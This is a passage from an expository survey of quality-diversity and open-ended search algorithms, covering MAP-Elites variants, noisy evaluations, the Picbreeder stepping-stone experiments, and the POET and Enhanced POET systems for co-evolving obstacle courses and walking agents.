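For example, suppose *k* is 1 and three solutions lie on a line. The one at position 0 has fitness 10, the one at 1 has fitness 9, and the one at 6 has fitness 2. The nearest fitter solution is 1 away for the solution with fitness 9 and 5 away for the solution with fitness 2. If the archive has room for two, it keeps the solutions with fitness 10 and 2.

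Over ten runs per task, this method had significantly higher QD-scores than MAP-Elites on a simulated two-legged walker and on a four-legged robot among obstacles, two tasks where no solution can reach some of the grid's cells. The two methods were about equal on the same four-legged robot without obstacles, where the grid fits the space well. The comparison is reasonably fair because Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues scored every method's solutions on a separate, randomly drawn grid.

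The change weakens the ratchet. A MAP-Elites elite can lose its place only to a better solution in its own cell. *From Admission to Retention* points out that Dominated Novelty Search re-ranks the entire pool every generation, so a discovery anywhere in the space can cause a solution to drop out.

*From Admission to Retention* also followed offspring over runs of 10,000 generations. Parents with short lineages were more likely to have offspring that entered the archive, whereas parents with long lineages were more likely to have offspring that were still there 1,000 generations later. Even so, favouring parents with long lineages did no better than choosing parents at random. Strongly favouring parents with high fitness did much worse, cutting the QD-score by 64% in the largest archive.

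Mouret and Clune had also found in preliminary tests that favouring certain cells as parents did not help. *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, however, reported gains from a "curiosity score", which favours parents whose earlier offspring entered the archive. The score cannot help choose among newcomers, because they have no offspring yet. The result from *From Admission to Retention* covers only one algorithm and three tasks, but it fits the idea that nobody can identify good stepping stones beforehand.

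Hedayatian and Nikolaidis go furthest and drop both the cells and the parent pool. Their algorithm, SQUAD, improves a fixed set of solutions all at once by gradient ascent, which adjusts each solution in the direction that most raises a single formula:

S = Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢ fⱼ) × exp(−dᵢⱼ² / γ²)

The first sum adds up the quality of every solution. The second runs over all pairs and subtracts a penalty that grows as the distance *dᵢⱼ* between their descriptors shrinks. γ sets how quickly the penalty falls with distance. Two solutions of quality 4 that behave identically are together worth 8 − 4 = 4, the same as one of them alone. If they behave very differently, they are worth nearly 8.

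In one test, the algorithms had to generate portraits of Tom Cruise that varied in age and hair length. SQUAD's QD-score was about 13,400, and the next best algorithm, a gradient-based variant of CMA-ME, scored 8,700. On a benchmark with only four descriptors, the CMA-ME variants did slightly better than SQUAD.

So a varied, high-quality collection doesn't always require building on stored solutions. But SQUAD needs exact gradients for both quality and behaviour, which many problems don't provide. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis expect that extending it to problems without gradients could run into deceptive landscapes, the difficulty that made stored stepping stones attractive.

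Some recent work uses an archive as training data instead. *EliteReplay* (2026) trained a language model on an archive of elites and compared it with the same model trained on independently drawn samples that took as much compute to generate. On two benchmarks, the model trained on elites solved a share of problems 8 to 9 percentage points higher within 128 attempts per problem. On the harder benchmark, it solved at most 37% of problems on the first attempt, against 52.5% for the full method, which adds reinforcement learning. The archive mainly widened the range of problems the model could solve when given many attempts.

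### Bad descriptors and bad cells

A poor descriptor can hide a stepping stone in both novelty search and MAP-Elites, but in MAP-Elites it can also make the algorithm delete one it has already stored. If the descriptors are height and weight, for example, a hopping robot and a crawling robot of the same size compete for one cell, and the algorithm keeps only the faster one.

*Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) still calls choosing the descriptor, fitness function and success condition the main difficulty in designing its type of MAP-Elites, because the choice takes expert knowledge. Its method instead samples many possible fitness functions and descriptors. Pugh and colleagues used several sets of descriptors in one run, which overcame some of the difficulties caused by a set that could not produce both quality and diversity.

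Coverage and QD-score can't detect this problem, because they measure variety only in the descriptors that the designer chose. Vassiliades and colleagues therefore tested their maze archives on 16 versions of a maze, each with passages blocked so that only one route to the goal was open. They checked whether the archive contained a robot that could follow that route.

If an archive has too few cells, many different solutions compete for each one, and the algorithm deletes more potential stepping stones. If it has too many, most new solutions land in empty cells and face no competition, so quality improves slowly. The same solutions will also get different coverage and QD-scores on different grids. Kent, Branke and colleagues (2022) proposed measures that don't need cells.

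An archive can grow without becoming more varied. In *QD-Rec* (2026), a language model decides whether each new entry is novel enough to store. The archive kept growing throughout the runs, but its diversity hardly changed after about 100 evaluations, probably because new entries were filling gaps in a region the archive already spanned.

The most basic limit is that the designer fixes the kinds of cell before the search starts. Mouret and Clune concede that MAP-Elites therefore cannot, by definition, show open-ended evolution. Beavers create new environments in which other species can specialise, but no solution in MAP-Elites can add a new kind of cell. Once every reachable cell has an elite, the search can only replace elites with better ones in the same cells.

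### Lucky elites

A cell's best score is guaranteed never to fall only if the scores are accurate. A walking robot may start each trial in a slightly different position, or its sensors may be noisy, so the same controller can get different scores. MAP-Elites normally tests each solution once.

Suppose a cell's elite reliably scores 6. A newcomer that averages 4 gets a lucky 9 on its only trial, so the algorithm stores it and deletes the better solution. Later, the algorithm rejects a candidate that reliably scores 8 because 8 is below the recorded 9. The replacement rule is meant to preserve gains, but here it has raised the cell's recorded score while lowering its true quality.

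Luck can also affect a solution's descriptor. A controller that behaves differently on every trial may land in several cells over time, including some that are hard to reach, so MAP-Elites tends to favour erratic solutions.

Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, measured how much lucky evaluations distort the archive on four simulated robot tasks, with ten runs for each setting. They retested every stored solution 512 times and rebuilt the archive from the median results. On the two-legged walker, MAP-Elites then had a lower QD-score than a method that filled the same kind of grid with random solutions. MAP-Elites had repeatedly mutated good solutions, which produced many similar candidates and so many chances for one to score well by luck.

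Testing every newcomer several times, the obvious remedy, worked surprisingly badly. With the smallest budget, it did worse than ordinary MAP-Elites. One reason may be that each extra trial uses an evaluation that could have gone to a new solution. Flageat and Cully's explanation is that early walkers are unreliable, so repeated testing rejects them before they can serve as stepping stones. They didn't test this directly, but the archives from these runs were smaller on some tasks.

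Two other remedies did better. Deep-Grid stores several solutions in each cell and lets any newcomer replace an old one, so a lucky solution doesn't stay forever. It was the best choice on three of the four tasks. Archive-sampling retests every stored solution each generation and averages the results. It also keeps a few reserves in each cell in case the elite turns out to belong in another cell. On the hardest task, a four-legged robot, Archive-sampling and a close variant clearly beat every other method.

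Researchers can also improve an archive after the search. In *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023) mutate the stored solutions to make them fitter and more likely to land in their own cells when tested again. They report that this raised the quality and coverage of every archive they tried by at least 50%.

Flageat and Cully conclude that it is better to admit varied solutions to the archive and re-examine them later than to admit only solutions that are reliable from the start. This means giving up the simplest version of the ratchet, in which a gain counts as permanent once the algorithm has recorded it.

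## Evidence that solutions pass through unlikely ancestors

The case for keeping stepping stones depends on good solutions often descending from ancestors that a search aimed at those solutions would have discarded. A family tree can show that a solution's ancestors looked nothing like it, but showing that the search needed those ancestors requires a control, such as a second search that keeps only the candidates closest to the goal.

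### Picbreeder

Much of the evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016 and let people breed pictures. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the software mutated and mixed the parents to make a new set. After some rounds, the user could publish an image, and anyone could start breeding from it. The published images were a pool of parents, as in MAP-Elites, but people chose the parents and nobody set an overall goal.

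A small neural network draws each image by computing each pixel's shade from the pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre. Some of the network's neurons compute waves or bell curves, so a single neuron can make a whole picture repeat or mirror itself. NEAT, the algorithm that evolved Lehman and Stanley's maze robots, also evolves these networks.

One of the site's best-known images is a skull that took 74 generations to evolve. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) shows its ancestors, which include images resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces an image of a car back through a frog and an eye to a face.

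Lineages like these are only weak evidence on their own. Any image produced by dozens of unplanned mutations will probably look unlike its early ancestors, and there may have been a more direct route to it.

### Turning the images into targets

Woolley and Stanley tried to evolve six Picbreeder images directly, making each one the target for the same algorithm and the same kind of network. A fitness function replaced the users and scored each candidate by how closely its pixels, and the differences between neighbouring pixels, matched the target. They raised the population from 15 to 150 and gave each target 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations.

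| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | none |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | none |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | none |

Only 26 of the 120 runs succeeded, and none reached the butterfly or the skull. The fitness function seems to work over short distances. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct wiring for the simple pattern, leaving the search only five weights to set, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, half of them within about 135 generations.

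Woolley and Stanley explain the failures by comparing two routes to the eye image. On Picbreeder, one user reached it in 12 generations, and the first seven or so images look nothing like an eye. The one successful automated run went through images that did resemble the target, and it took 4,840 generations. They argue that a better measure of resemblance would make the problem worse, because it would penalise the early images on the short route more heavily.

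A shortage of computing can't explain the result. Each automated run could test 4.5 million images, while the skull's direct line of descent used 74 generations of 15, or 1,110 images. Picbreeder's users also bred thousands of images that did not lead to the skull. The surviving records cover 9,758 published images, and Earle and colleagues put the average session at slightly over 20 generations. The whole site therefore produced roughly three million candidates, still fewer than a single automated run.

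The choice of targets is a bigger problem. Nobody on Picbreeder had set out to breed the skull, and if users had bred a convincing teapot instead, the teapot could have been the target. The skull became a target only after it had been found, so there is little reason to expect a second search to find the same image. Woolley and Stanley concede that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. They think it is fairer to judge a search by whether it keeps producing interesting images. Their experiment is good evidence that resemblance to the target is a poor guide for finding these images, but it doesn't show that an undirected search is a better way to reach a goal chosen beforehand.

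Their follow-up, *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), comes closer to testing that, because the goal was to reach the exit of Lehman and Stanley's deceptive mazes. A person picked promising robots on a screen and could start a short novelty search from them. This did three to four times better than novelty search alone. But someone watching the robots can probably tell which are on a useful path, so the person's judgement may have brought the goal back into the search.

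### What the route leaves inside the network

Woolley and Stanley also found that the automated runs produced more complex networks. Successful runs on the simple pattern averaged 23 connections, compared with 5 in the original. They argue that a search for resemblance adds small patches one at a time, wherever they raise the score.

Some of the extra size may also come from running for thousands of generations, since NEAT tends to add structure as it runs and the best networks ended up at roughly the same size whatever the target. For the skull, the original network is the larger one. It has 57 connections, while the networks that Woolley and Stanley show from their failed runs all have fewer than 30. Those runs may never have built a network big enough to draw the skull.

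In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) made a more careful comparison, between two networks that draw the same image. They rewrote the skull network as a standard layered network without changing what it computed. They then trained the same layered architecture from random weights until it drew the same skull, using stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error.

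Gradient descent can reach the skull without first producing a crescent or a dish, which limits what Woolley and Stanley's result can show. It failed on the network's original wiring but worked after the conversion into layers. Whether a search needs an unlikely ancestor therefore depends on the search method as well as the problem, and a target that mutation and selection fail to reach may be easy for another method.

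Still, the two networks draw the skull in very different ways. Kumar and colleagues plotted each neuron's response to every pixel as an image to see how each network builds up the picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves don't become symmetric until the final layer. Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one idea, such as symmetry, in several unconnected places, and entangled because features that ought to vary separately interfere with one another.

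Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, every weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way. They chose which examples to show, but they published the full set. The difference also held when they moved the weights in random directions, when they trained networks with more conventional neurons, and for two other Picbreeder images.

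Their explanation is the order of discovery. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like faces, and had eyes and a mouth before they looked like a skull. Each generation inherited these features and built on them. If this is right, a stepping stone brings the search nearer to its destination and also passes on an internal organisation that makes later changes easier, and a network that reaches the same picture by another route lacks that organisation.

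The comparison is hard to interpret because the two networks differ in several ways at once. The Picbreeder network grew from a tiny one by mutation, with people choosing which versions to keep, while the other had a fixed size and was trained by gradients to reduce an error score. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet understands how much NEAT contributes. They think the lack of a fixed goal may matter more, and cite Woolley and Stanley's bloated networks as evidence, but that evidence is weaker if running time accounts for part of the bloat. Human taste may also matter. Kumar and colleagues note that people tend to like symmetry, so Picbreeder's users may have selected for tidy networks without knowing it.

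Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder, replacing its users with a vision-language model (an AI model that interprets images and text) and keeping the site's other rules. The model ran 2,000 breeding sessions in each of six repetitions. In a control version, the computer made every choice at random.

The model's archive was barely more varied than the random one, scoring 0.614 against 0.612 on a measure of visual spread, while the human archive scored 0.681. The model clearly beat random choice at producing images that resembled everyday objects, and came close to the humans. But it branched repeatedly from the same few images, and it took a more cautious route to a car than the humans did, through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

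Giving the model 1,000 different personalities raised the visual score to 0.665, though 10 to 20% of those archives consisted of noisy, uninterpretable patterns. Reproducing what happened on Picbreeder evidently depends on who chooses from the archive, not only on having a shared archive that anyone can branch from.

### Keeping the goal and adding an archive

Woolley and Stanley's automated search had a goal and discarded whatever scored badly against it, and either could have caused the failures. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, returned to the task of recreating images that people had bred, using a quality-diversity search. They hypothesized that it would collect better stepping stones, and they report that it matched the images far better than an objective-based search did.

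This comparison is the best answer to the complaint about targets picked after the fact, since both methods had to match the same images. It also suggests that having a goal was less of a problem than discarding everything that didn't yet resemble it. But objective-based search was already well known to fail on this task, so a difference was more likely to appear there. The result also concerns how well the finished images matched the targets, so it supports the stepping-stone explanation only indirectly.

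Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune tested goal switching more directly with their Innovation Engine, whose niches are the classes that an image classifier recognises. The best image in one class may have offspring that the classifier rates as the best example of a quite different class. Mouret and Clune cite this work, in which MAP-Elites outperformed searches that each targeted a single class.

Those single-class searches are the right control because they had the same kind of goal and lacked only the chance to borrow from other classes. But the comparison relies on the classifier's confidence, and a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better picture. The same three researchers reported in 2015 that such classifiers can be highly confident about images that people can't recognise at all.

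### Tracing ancestors in modular robots

The Picbreeder evidence comes from individual lineages, whereas Nordmoen, Veenstra and colleagues (2021) analysed ancestry across whole populations in *MAP-Elites Enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics*. They evolved simulated robots made of up to 20 modules, some rigid and some with a motorised joint. Fitness was the distance a robot covered in 20 seconds, and the two descriptors were the number of modules of each type.

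Nordmoen and colleagues compared three algorithms. One selected only for distance. NSGA-II treated distance and differences in body as separate objectives, so it rewarded variety without a MAP-Elites archive. MAP-Elites used the curiosity score to choose parents. They tuned the mutation settings of all three beforehand and gave each algorithm 100,000 evaluations in each of 30 runs, which addresses the objection about unequal budgets better than any of the Picbreeder studies does. MAP-Elites found significantly faster robots than either of the others.

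They then found all the ancestors of every robot in the final populations and placed them on the grid of body types. The ancestors of the MAP-Elites robots were spread over the largest part of the grid. Robots from the search that selected only for distance had far more ancestors, but these had much the same body types.

NSGA-II kept a quite varied population of robots, but each robot's own ancestors varied little because lineages rarely crossed from one kind of robot to another. A varied population may therefore contain many potential stepping stones that no lineage uses.

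Nordmoen and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicted the best speed from the variety and quality of the ancestors. It accounted for about 91% of the variation, but that doesn't establish that variety helped, because both ancestral variety and speed tend to rise as a run goes on. MAP-Elites is also designed to keep different bodies, so its lineages were likely to include more of them whether or not they helped. The ancestors were generally fast as well as varied, so the result does not show that good solutions descend from ones with bad scores.

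A further experiment gives stronger evidence because it changed the stored robots and kept the algorithms the same. Nordmoen and colleagues moved the final populations to two harder terrains with walls and continued the search for 50,000 evaluations. MAP-Elites did best when each algorithm started from its own population. When all three started from the robots that MAP-Elites had collected, the algorithms' results did not differ significantly. On these terrains, MAP-Elites' advantage apparently came from its stored collection, which the other algorithms could also use.

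In an earlier study of the same problem, Nordmoen and colleagues found no measurable difference between the three algorithms. They attribute the change in results to the curiosity score. If they are right, keeping varied solutions was not enough on this task, and the rule for choosing parents also mattered.

### Variety without an archive

Variety may still be what matters, rather than the archive. NSGA-II's worse performance is some evidence against this, but NSGA-II is only one way of rewarding variety. Nordmoen and colleagues suspect that its two extra objectives left it less opportunity to improve speed.

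*Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination* (Meyerson and Miikkulainen, 2017) identifies another weakness of such methods. Suppose behaviour is a position on a line, and four solutions sit at positions 0, 10, 11 and 21, with fitness 0, 11, 10 and 0. The algorithm has to delete one, and it scores novelty as the average distance to the two nearest neighbours. It deletes the solution at 11, which is as novel as the one at 10 but less fit. This does little harm, because the similar, fitter solution at 10 survives.

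If the last solution moves just one unit, from 21 to 22, its novelty rises from 10.5 to 11.5. That is now higher than the novelty of the solution at 0, which has the same fitness and a novelty of 10.5. The solution at 11 also becomes slightly more novel, enough to survive. The algorithm therefore deletes the solution at 0, a possible stepping stone at the opposite end of the line, and the remaining solutions cover 12 units when they could have covered 22.

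Meyerson and Miikkulainen show that this happens in three common ways of combining novelty with fitness, including novelty search with local competition. MAP-Elites avoids it, because its solutions compete only within a cell. They propose a rule that works without cells, under which one solution *x* eliminates another, *y*, if

f(x) − f(y) ≥ d(x, y)

Here *f* is fitness and *d* is the distance between the two behaviours. A solution can lose only to one whose fitness exceeds its own by at least the distance between them. They report that an algorithm based on this rule did better than existing ones on problems that contain useful stepping stones. A rule like this protects unusual solutions by limiting which others can remove them, and an archive with cells is one way to impose such a rule.

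*Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) argues that a search can solve deceptive problems without explicitly maintaining diversity. Few studies have compared quality-diversity methods with searches that pursue several real objectives at once, rather than one objective plus a reward for variety, so this part of the dispute remains open.

Go-Explore, an algorithm that plays video games, uses its archive differently. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), a paper on a system that invents its own problems, describes Go-Explore as storing interestingly different stepping stones, returning to one, exploring from there and storing any new ones it finds. In a game, a stepping stone is a situation the player has reached. A player that had to start each attempt from the beginning would need to repeat the whole route before trying anything new, and might easily fail on the way.

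An archive also lets a search return to positions it has already reached. This helps whether or not the ancestors look unlikely, because even an obviously promising position is useless if the search can't get back to it. High scores from a system with an archive would therefore be weak evidence that solutions pass through unlikely ancestors. A fair test would need a control that could return to stored positions but kept only the highest-scoring ones.

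### Problems without deception

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on problems where they expected direct search to struggle. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) lists many experiments in which quality-diversity search found a better single solution than a search that aimed only for the best one. The list is too favourable in at least one case. It includes Mouret and Clune's soft robots, but the best simulated robot their method found was not significantly faster than those the other methods found.

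Unlikely ancestors seem to matter much less when the score does lead towards the goal, though keeping unusual solutions may still save time. Fitness search always solved Lehman and Stanley's medium maze, but more slowly than novelty search. In Woolley and Stanley's experiments, fitness search nearly always found the simple pattern once the network's wiring was right.

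## POET: inventing problems along with their solutions

Every search described so far works on a problem that people chose beforehand. The maze or terrain stays the same however good the robots become, so the search eventually runs out of new kinds of solutions to add to the archive.

Biological evolution keeps going because living things keep creating new problems for one another. Tall trees hold leaves that few animals can reach, and giraffes and caterpillars solve that problem in different ways. A search could also alter its problems as well as its solutions. It would then need a way to choose which new problems to keep, because a randomly altered obstacle course may be trivial or impossible, and a robot learns little from either.

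### Minimal criteria

Lehman and Stanley had already suggested a minimal criterion for mazes that robots could leave. In 2010 they turned the idea into a method called minimal criteria novelty search, in which the candidates that meet the criterion compete on novelty. The criterion excludes useless behaviour without ranking the rest by how close it comes to a goal.

Jonathan Brant and Stanley extended the idea to problems in 2017. Their method, minimal criterion coevolution, evolves a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that try to solve them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. Neither gains anything by exceeding this criterion. In a single run, the mazes became more complex and the networks continued to solve them, without a behaviour descriptor or an archive.

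*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* describes two weaknesses in this method. Once a network has solved a maze, nothing pushes its descendants to solve it better. A new maze also survives only if some current network can solve it, so the algorithm deletes a mutated maze that is slightly too hard for every network, even if one of them could master it with a little practice.

### How POET works

POET pairs each problem with its own agent, which practises on that problem. Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley developed it at Uber AI Labs and tested it in 2019 on a simulated two-legged walker that must cross an obstacle course. The walker gains points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body and straining its motors, and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

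A short list of numbers describes each course: the range of stump heights, the range of gap widths, the height and number of stairs, and the roughness of the ground. A run starts with flat ground and a neural network with random weights. POET then repeats four steps, though it carries out only the third in every round:

1. Copy and alter some courses. A course can become a parent if its agent scores 200 or more. POET makes 512 altered copies of such courses, each with a copy of its parent's agent.
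2. Filter the new courses. POET keeps a course only if the inherited agent scores between 50 and 300 on it. It then admits a limited number, starting with the most novel.
3. Let each agent practise on its own course. POET tries 512 slightly altered versions of the agent's network and shifts the weights towards the versions that scored best.
4. Attempt transfers. POET tests every agent on every other course, both as it is and after one step of practice there. If the best visitor beats the resident agent, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

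For the second step, POET applies the novelty search formula, with *k* set to 5, to the numbers that describe each present and past course. It also tests its current agents on each new course before admitting it, and rejects the course if it is too easy for the best of them.

The paper is inconsistent about which courses enter first. Its supplement ranks them by novelty, but its main text gives priority to those with the lowest scores. The second rule would favour hard courses over unfamiliar ones, so it could change the direction of a run.

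POET's lower limit of 50 lets it keep unsolved problems that minimal criterion coevolution discards. A walker that scores 50 hasn't solved the course, but it has made enough progress to suggest that further training will help.

In the main experiments, POET held at most 20 active pairs. When new pairs pushed the total past 20, it removed the oldest courses along with their agents. According to the supplement, POET then discards the agents and keeps only the numbers that describe each past course, which it uses to measure novelty.

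POET has a parent pool with 20 places and a separate, growing record of past courses. An agent that leaves the pool can't return, even if it would have been the ideal starting point for a course that POET invents much later. What it learned survives only in its descendants, including copies that moved to other courses. MAP-Elites, by contrast, can keep an elite for an entire run and use it as a parent even after a long time without selecting it.

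### A walker that learned to stand

In one run, the agent on the original flat course learned to move forward in a crouch, almost kneeling. This gait works on flat ground but is a local optimum.

At iteration 400, POET created a child of the flat course by adding small stumps. The child course's agent inherited a crouching gait from the flat course's agent and kept stumbling. Over several hundred iterations, it learned to stand up and jump over the stumps. At iteration 1,175, POET tried this agent on the flat course, where it outperformed the crouching agent and replaced it. With further training there, it developed a faster gait that used less energy.

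To test the effect of transfer, the researchers switched it off and let the crouching agent practise on flat ground for 3,000 iterations. The agent scored 309, and its gait never changed substantially. With the same amount of computation, the agent that had learned among the stumps scored 349.

The improvement is only about 13%, and both agents comfortably solved the flat course. The researchers also picked this case because it was interesting. Still, the control is good because it isolates the effect of the detour. The result also shows a limit of ordinary training plans, which move from easy tasks to hard ones. The agent needed a harder task to get better at an easier one, and few trainers would think of adding stumps to teach a robot to walk on flat ground.

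### Comparing POET with direct training

The main claim for POET is that it solves courses that direct training can't. To test this, the researchers took three courses that POET had created and solved, one with wide gaps, one with rugged ground and one with high stumps. They trained new agents on each course from scratch, using the same optimizer that POET uses. They did five runs per course, each of up to 16,000 steps.

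Success requires a score of 230, and the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The best score was 24.0 on a giant staircase and 19.2 on a course that mixed gaps with stumps.

These agents typically walked up to an obstacle and stopped. On the course with gaps, one agent slowly lowered a foot to the bottom of the first wide gap and balanced there until time ran out. This happened because the scoring rule lets an agent that stops keep the few points it has earned, but deducts 100 points from one that tries to jump and fails. The fitness function is deceptive in the strict sense, since it penalizes the clumsy early jumps an agent would have to make before it could jump well.

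To try to avoid this trap, the researchers built a gradual curriculum. It started on flat ground and made the obstacles harder in small random steps towards the target course, moving on whenever the agent scored 200. The targets were 18 courses that POET had solved, six from each of three runs, and the researchers made five attempts at each.

The researchers graded the target courses by how many of three conditions they met: stumps at least 2.4 high, gaps at least 6 wide and roughness of at least 4.5. These are 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the values in the standard "hardcore" version of the task. A course is "challenging" if it meets one condition, "very challenging" if it meets two and "extremely challenging" if it meets all three. The curriculum often solved the challenging courses, but it failed on the two harder grades and fell further short as the grade rose.

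The researchers gave each curriculum as many optimization steps as POET had used to solve the same course, but they counted only the steps along that course's own line of ancestors. POET was training up to 20 agents at once, so much of its computation went into courses outside that line. That extra work gave POET a chance to find a good route, and the curriculum got no equivalent. A stricter control would have used a whole run's computation to try many different curricula for the same target.

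The choice of targets is a more basic problem, much as it was with the Picbreeder skull. Every target was a course that POET had already solved, and POET admits a course only if one of its agents can already make some progress on it. The targets were therefore bound to be within reach of POET's agents, but not necessarily of an agent starting from scratch. The experiments show that POET can solve courses on which direct training fails, but not that it would solve a hard course somebody else had chosen. The researchers say that POET can't guarantee reaching a particular target.

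The statistical evidence is also limited. POET solved each course only once, so there is one POET score to compare with five from direct training. The researchers' test treats that one score as POET's average, but nobody knows how much the score would vary, because a second run would invent different courses.

Each POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, so there were only three. Dharna, Togelius and Soros (2020), in *Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents*, cite this small number in warning that POET's dynamics are still largely unknown.

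In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) ran a more careful comparison using an improved version of the system. They chose target courses by a fixed rule, taking the one with the lowest initial score from each of three groups in a run: the first 10% solved, the middle and the last 10%. Five runs gave them 15 targets.

They also tried a second optimizer, PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Their curriculum started with the target landscape completely flattened, then raised it to full height in steps of 2%. The computing budget now included the transfer attempts into the target's ancestor courses.

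Across 300 control runs, direct training and the curriculum could both solve courses from early in a POET run, but they did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones. Neither solved any of the late courses.

This addresses the concern that the first result depended on one optimizer or one awkward curriculum, but not the concern about selection, because the targets were still courses that POET had solved.

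### What transfer adds

POET tries many courses at once and lets agents move between them, and either feature could explain its success. In each of the three original runs, courses tested visiting agents about 19,000 times. A visitor replaced the resident agent 54% of the time in the first run and 49% of the time in each of the other two.

The replacement rate was near one half, but many of these replacements were probably mistakes. Scores vary from trial to trial. A visitor was tested both as it was and after a step of practice, and it needed to beat the resident only once. This is the problem of lucky elites again, and it could lead POET to discard an agent that was better on average.

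Under Wang and colleagues' stricter rule, a visiting agent replaces a resident only if it beats the best of the resident's last five scores, both before and after a step of training. The replacement rate fell from 50% to 22%, but POET still created and solved courses of the same difficulty and variety, with only about 80% of the computation. So more than half of the original replacements seem to have been unnecessary.

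The number of transfers is therefore a poor measure of their value. Better evidence comes from three further runs of the original POET with transfer switched off, which solved no extremely challenging courses. To measure each version's coverage, the researchers drew 3,000 random courses across the three grades and found the distance from each to the nearest course that version had solved. The distances were significantly shorter for the runs with transfer.

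The comparison of POET with and without transfer is the most informative experiment in the original paper. Both versions invented their own courses, so neither had the advantage of choosing the targets. Both also trained many agents side by side, so the comparison isolates the effect of transfer. However, the p-value below 10⁻¹⁵ comes from treating the 3,000 sampled courses as independent evidence, when there were only three runs of each version.

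The amount of computation may also matter. With 20 active pairs, one round of transfers gives 19 visitors a step of practice on each of 20 courses, or 380 steps, while an ordinary iteration takes 20. The runs without transfer skipped this extra work, and the paper doesn't mention any additional practice to make up for it. The crouching walker suggests that extra practice wouldn't always have helped, but that was one agent on one course.

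### An open-ended supply of courses

The original POET must also eventually run out of useful new problems, because its courses contain only a few types of obstacle, each with a maximum size.

Wang and colleagues replaced the list of numbers with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position as input and returns the height of the ground there. Picbreeder's networks drew pictures in much the same way, and NEAT evolves both kinds. The ground is usually flat or sloping at first and becomes more intricate as the networks grow. In principle, a large enough network could produce any shape.

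This change broke the old measure of novelty, which compared the lists of numbers, because two networks can have very different wiring and draw nearly the same hill. So Wang and colleagues compared courses by how the agents rank on them. The system tests every active and past agent on a new course, limits extreme scores, and converts the results to ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two courses is the straight-line distance between their lists of ranks.

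Suppose there are three agents, and the third walks with one leg raised. On flat ground, they score 280, 250 and 200, so their ranks are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. On slightly rougher ground, they score 220, 190 and 140. Every agent does worse, but the ranks don't change, so the distance between the two courses is 0 and the second one isn't novel. On a course with stumps, the raised leg helps, and the scores are 70, 100 and 210. The ranks are now −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the distance from the flat course is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.4.

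Because no one has to specify beforehand which features of a course matter, the measure depends less on a designer than novelty search and MAP-Elites do. But it can detect only differences that affect the agents currently in the system. If all three agents above had walked normally, the course with stumps might have looked like any other difficult course.

On the original type of obstacle course, the new measure produced the same range of difficulty and variety as the hand-made one but needed 82% more computation. It also requires the system to keep past agents, which the original POET discarded. The archive therefore holds more than before, but the past agents in it are used only to measure novelty and don't become parents.

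Wang and colleagues write that POET "collects an ever-expanding set of stepping stones". The phrase describes the archive better than the pool of possible parents, which was capped at 40 pairs in their experiments.

They also used a measure called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, to tell whether a run was still producing anything new. A new course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard, judged against all the agents the run has produced so far, and if the system eventually solves it. The first condition excludes courses that agents can already handle, and the second excludes impossible ones.

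Wang and colleagues ran each system five times for 60,000 iterations. The count for the original POET stopped rising after about 20,000 iterations, while the count for Enhanced POET kept rising almost in a straight line, slowing slightly after 30,000.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the new way of drawing courses. The comparison also involved a new novelty measure and transfer rule, but in separate tests with the old type of course, neither change produced harder or more varied courses. The team still expects the count to flatten eventually, because a small walker can physically cross only so many obstacle courses. Researchers have since used language models to write environments, which widens the range of possible problems much further.

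ANNECS has its own weakness because it measures novelty against the system's own agents, and POET produces specialists. When Wang and colleagues tested the agents from one run on its first 80 courses, the agents mostly failed on courses that came much later than their own and had only limited success on earlier ones. A walker that could handle every kind of ground would find many new courses too easy, and those courses would not count, so a high count partly reflects how narrow the agents are.

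### POET in video games

Bipedal walking suits POET well because the score gives steady feedback and most courses are passable. Games are harder for POET because a level may be impossible and a player may score nothing until the last move. Dharna and colleagues adapted POET to simple two-dimensional games in a system called PINSKY.

In PINSKY's main game, based on *Zelda*, the player has to pick up a key and carry it to a door while monsters chase the player. A harder version can have several doors, and the player must visit all of them. In Solarfox, the player collects coins while avoiding enemy fire. PINSKY makes new levels by adding, removing or moving tiles, such as walls, keys and monsters.

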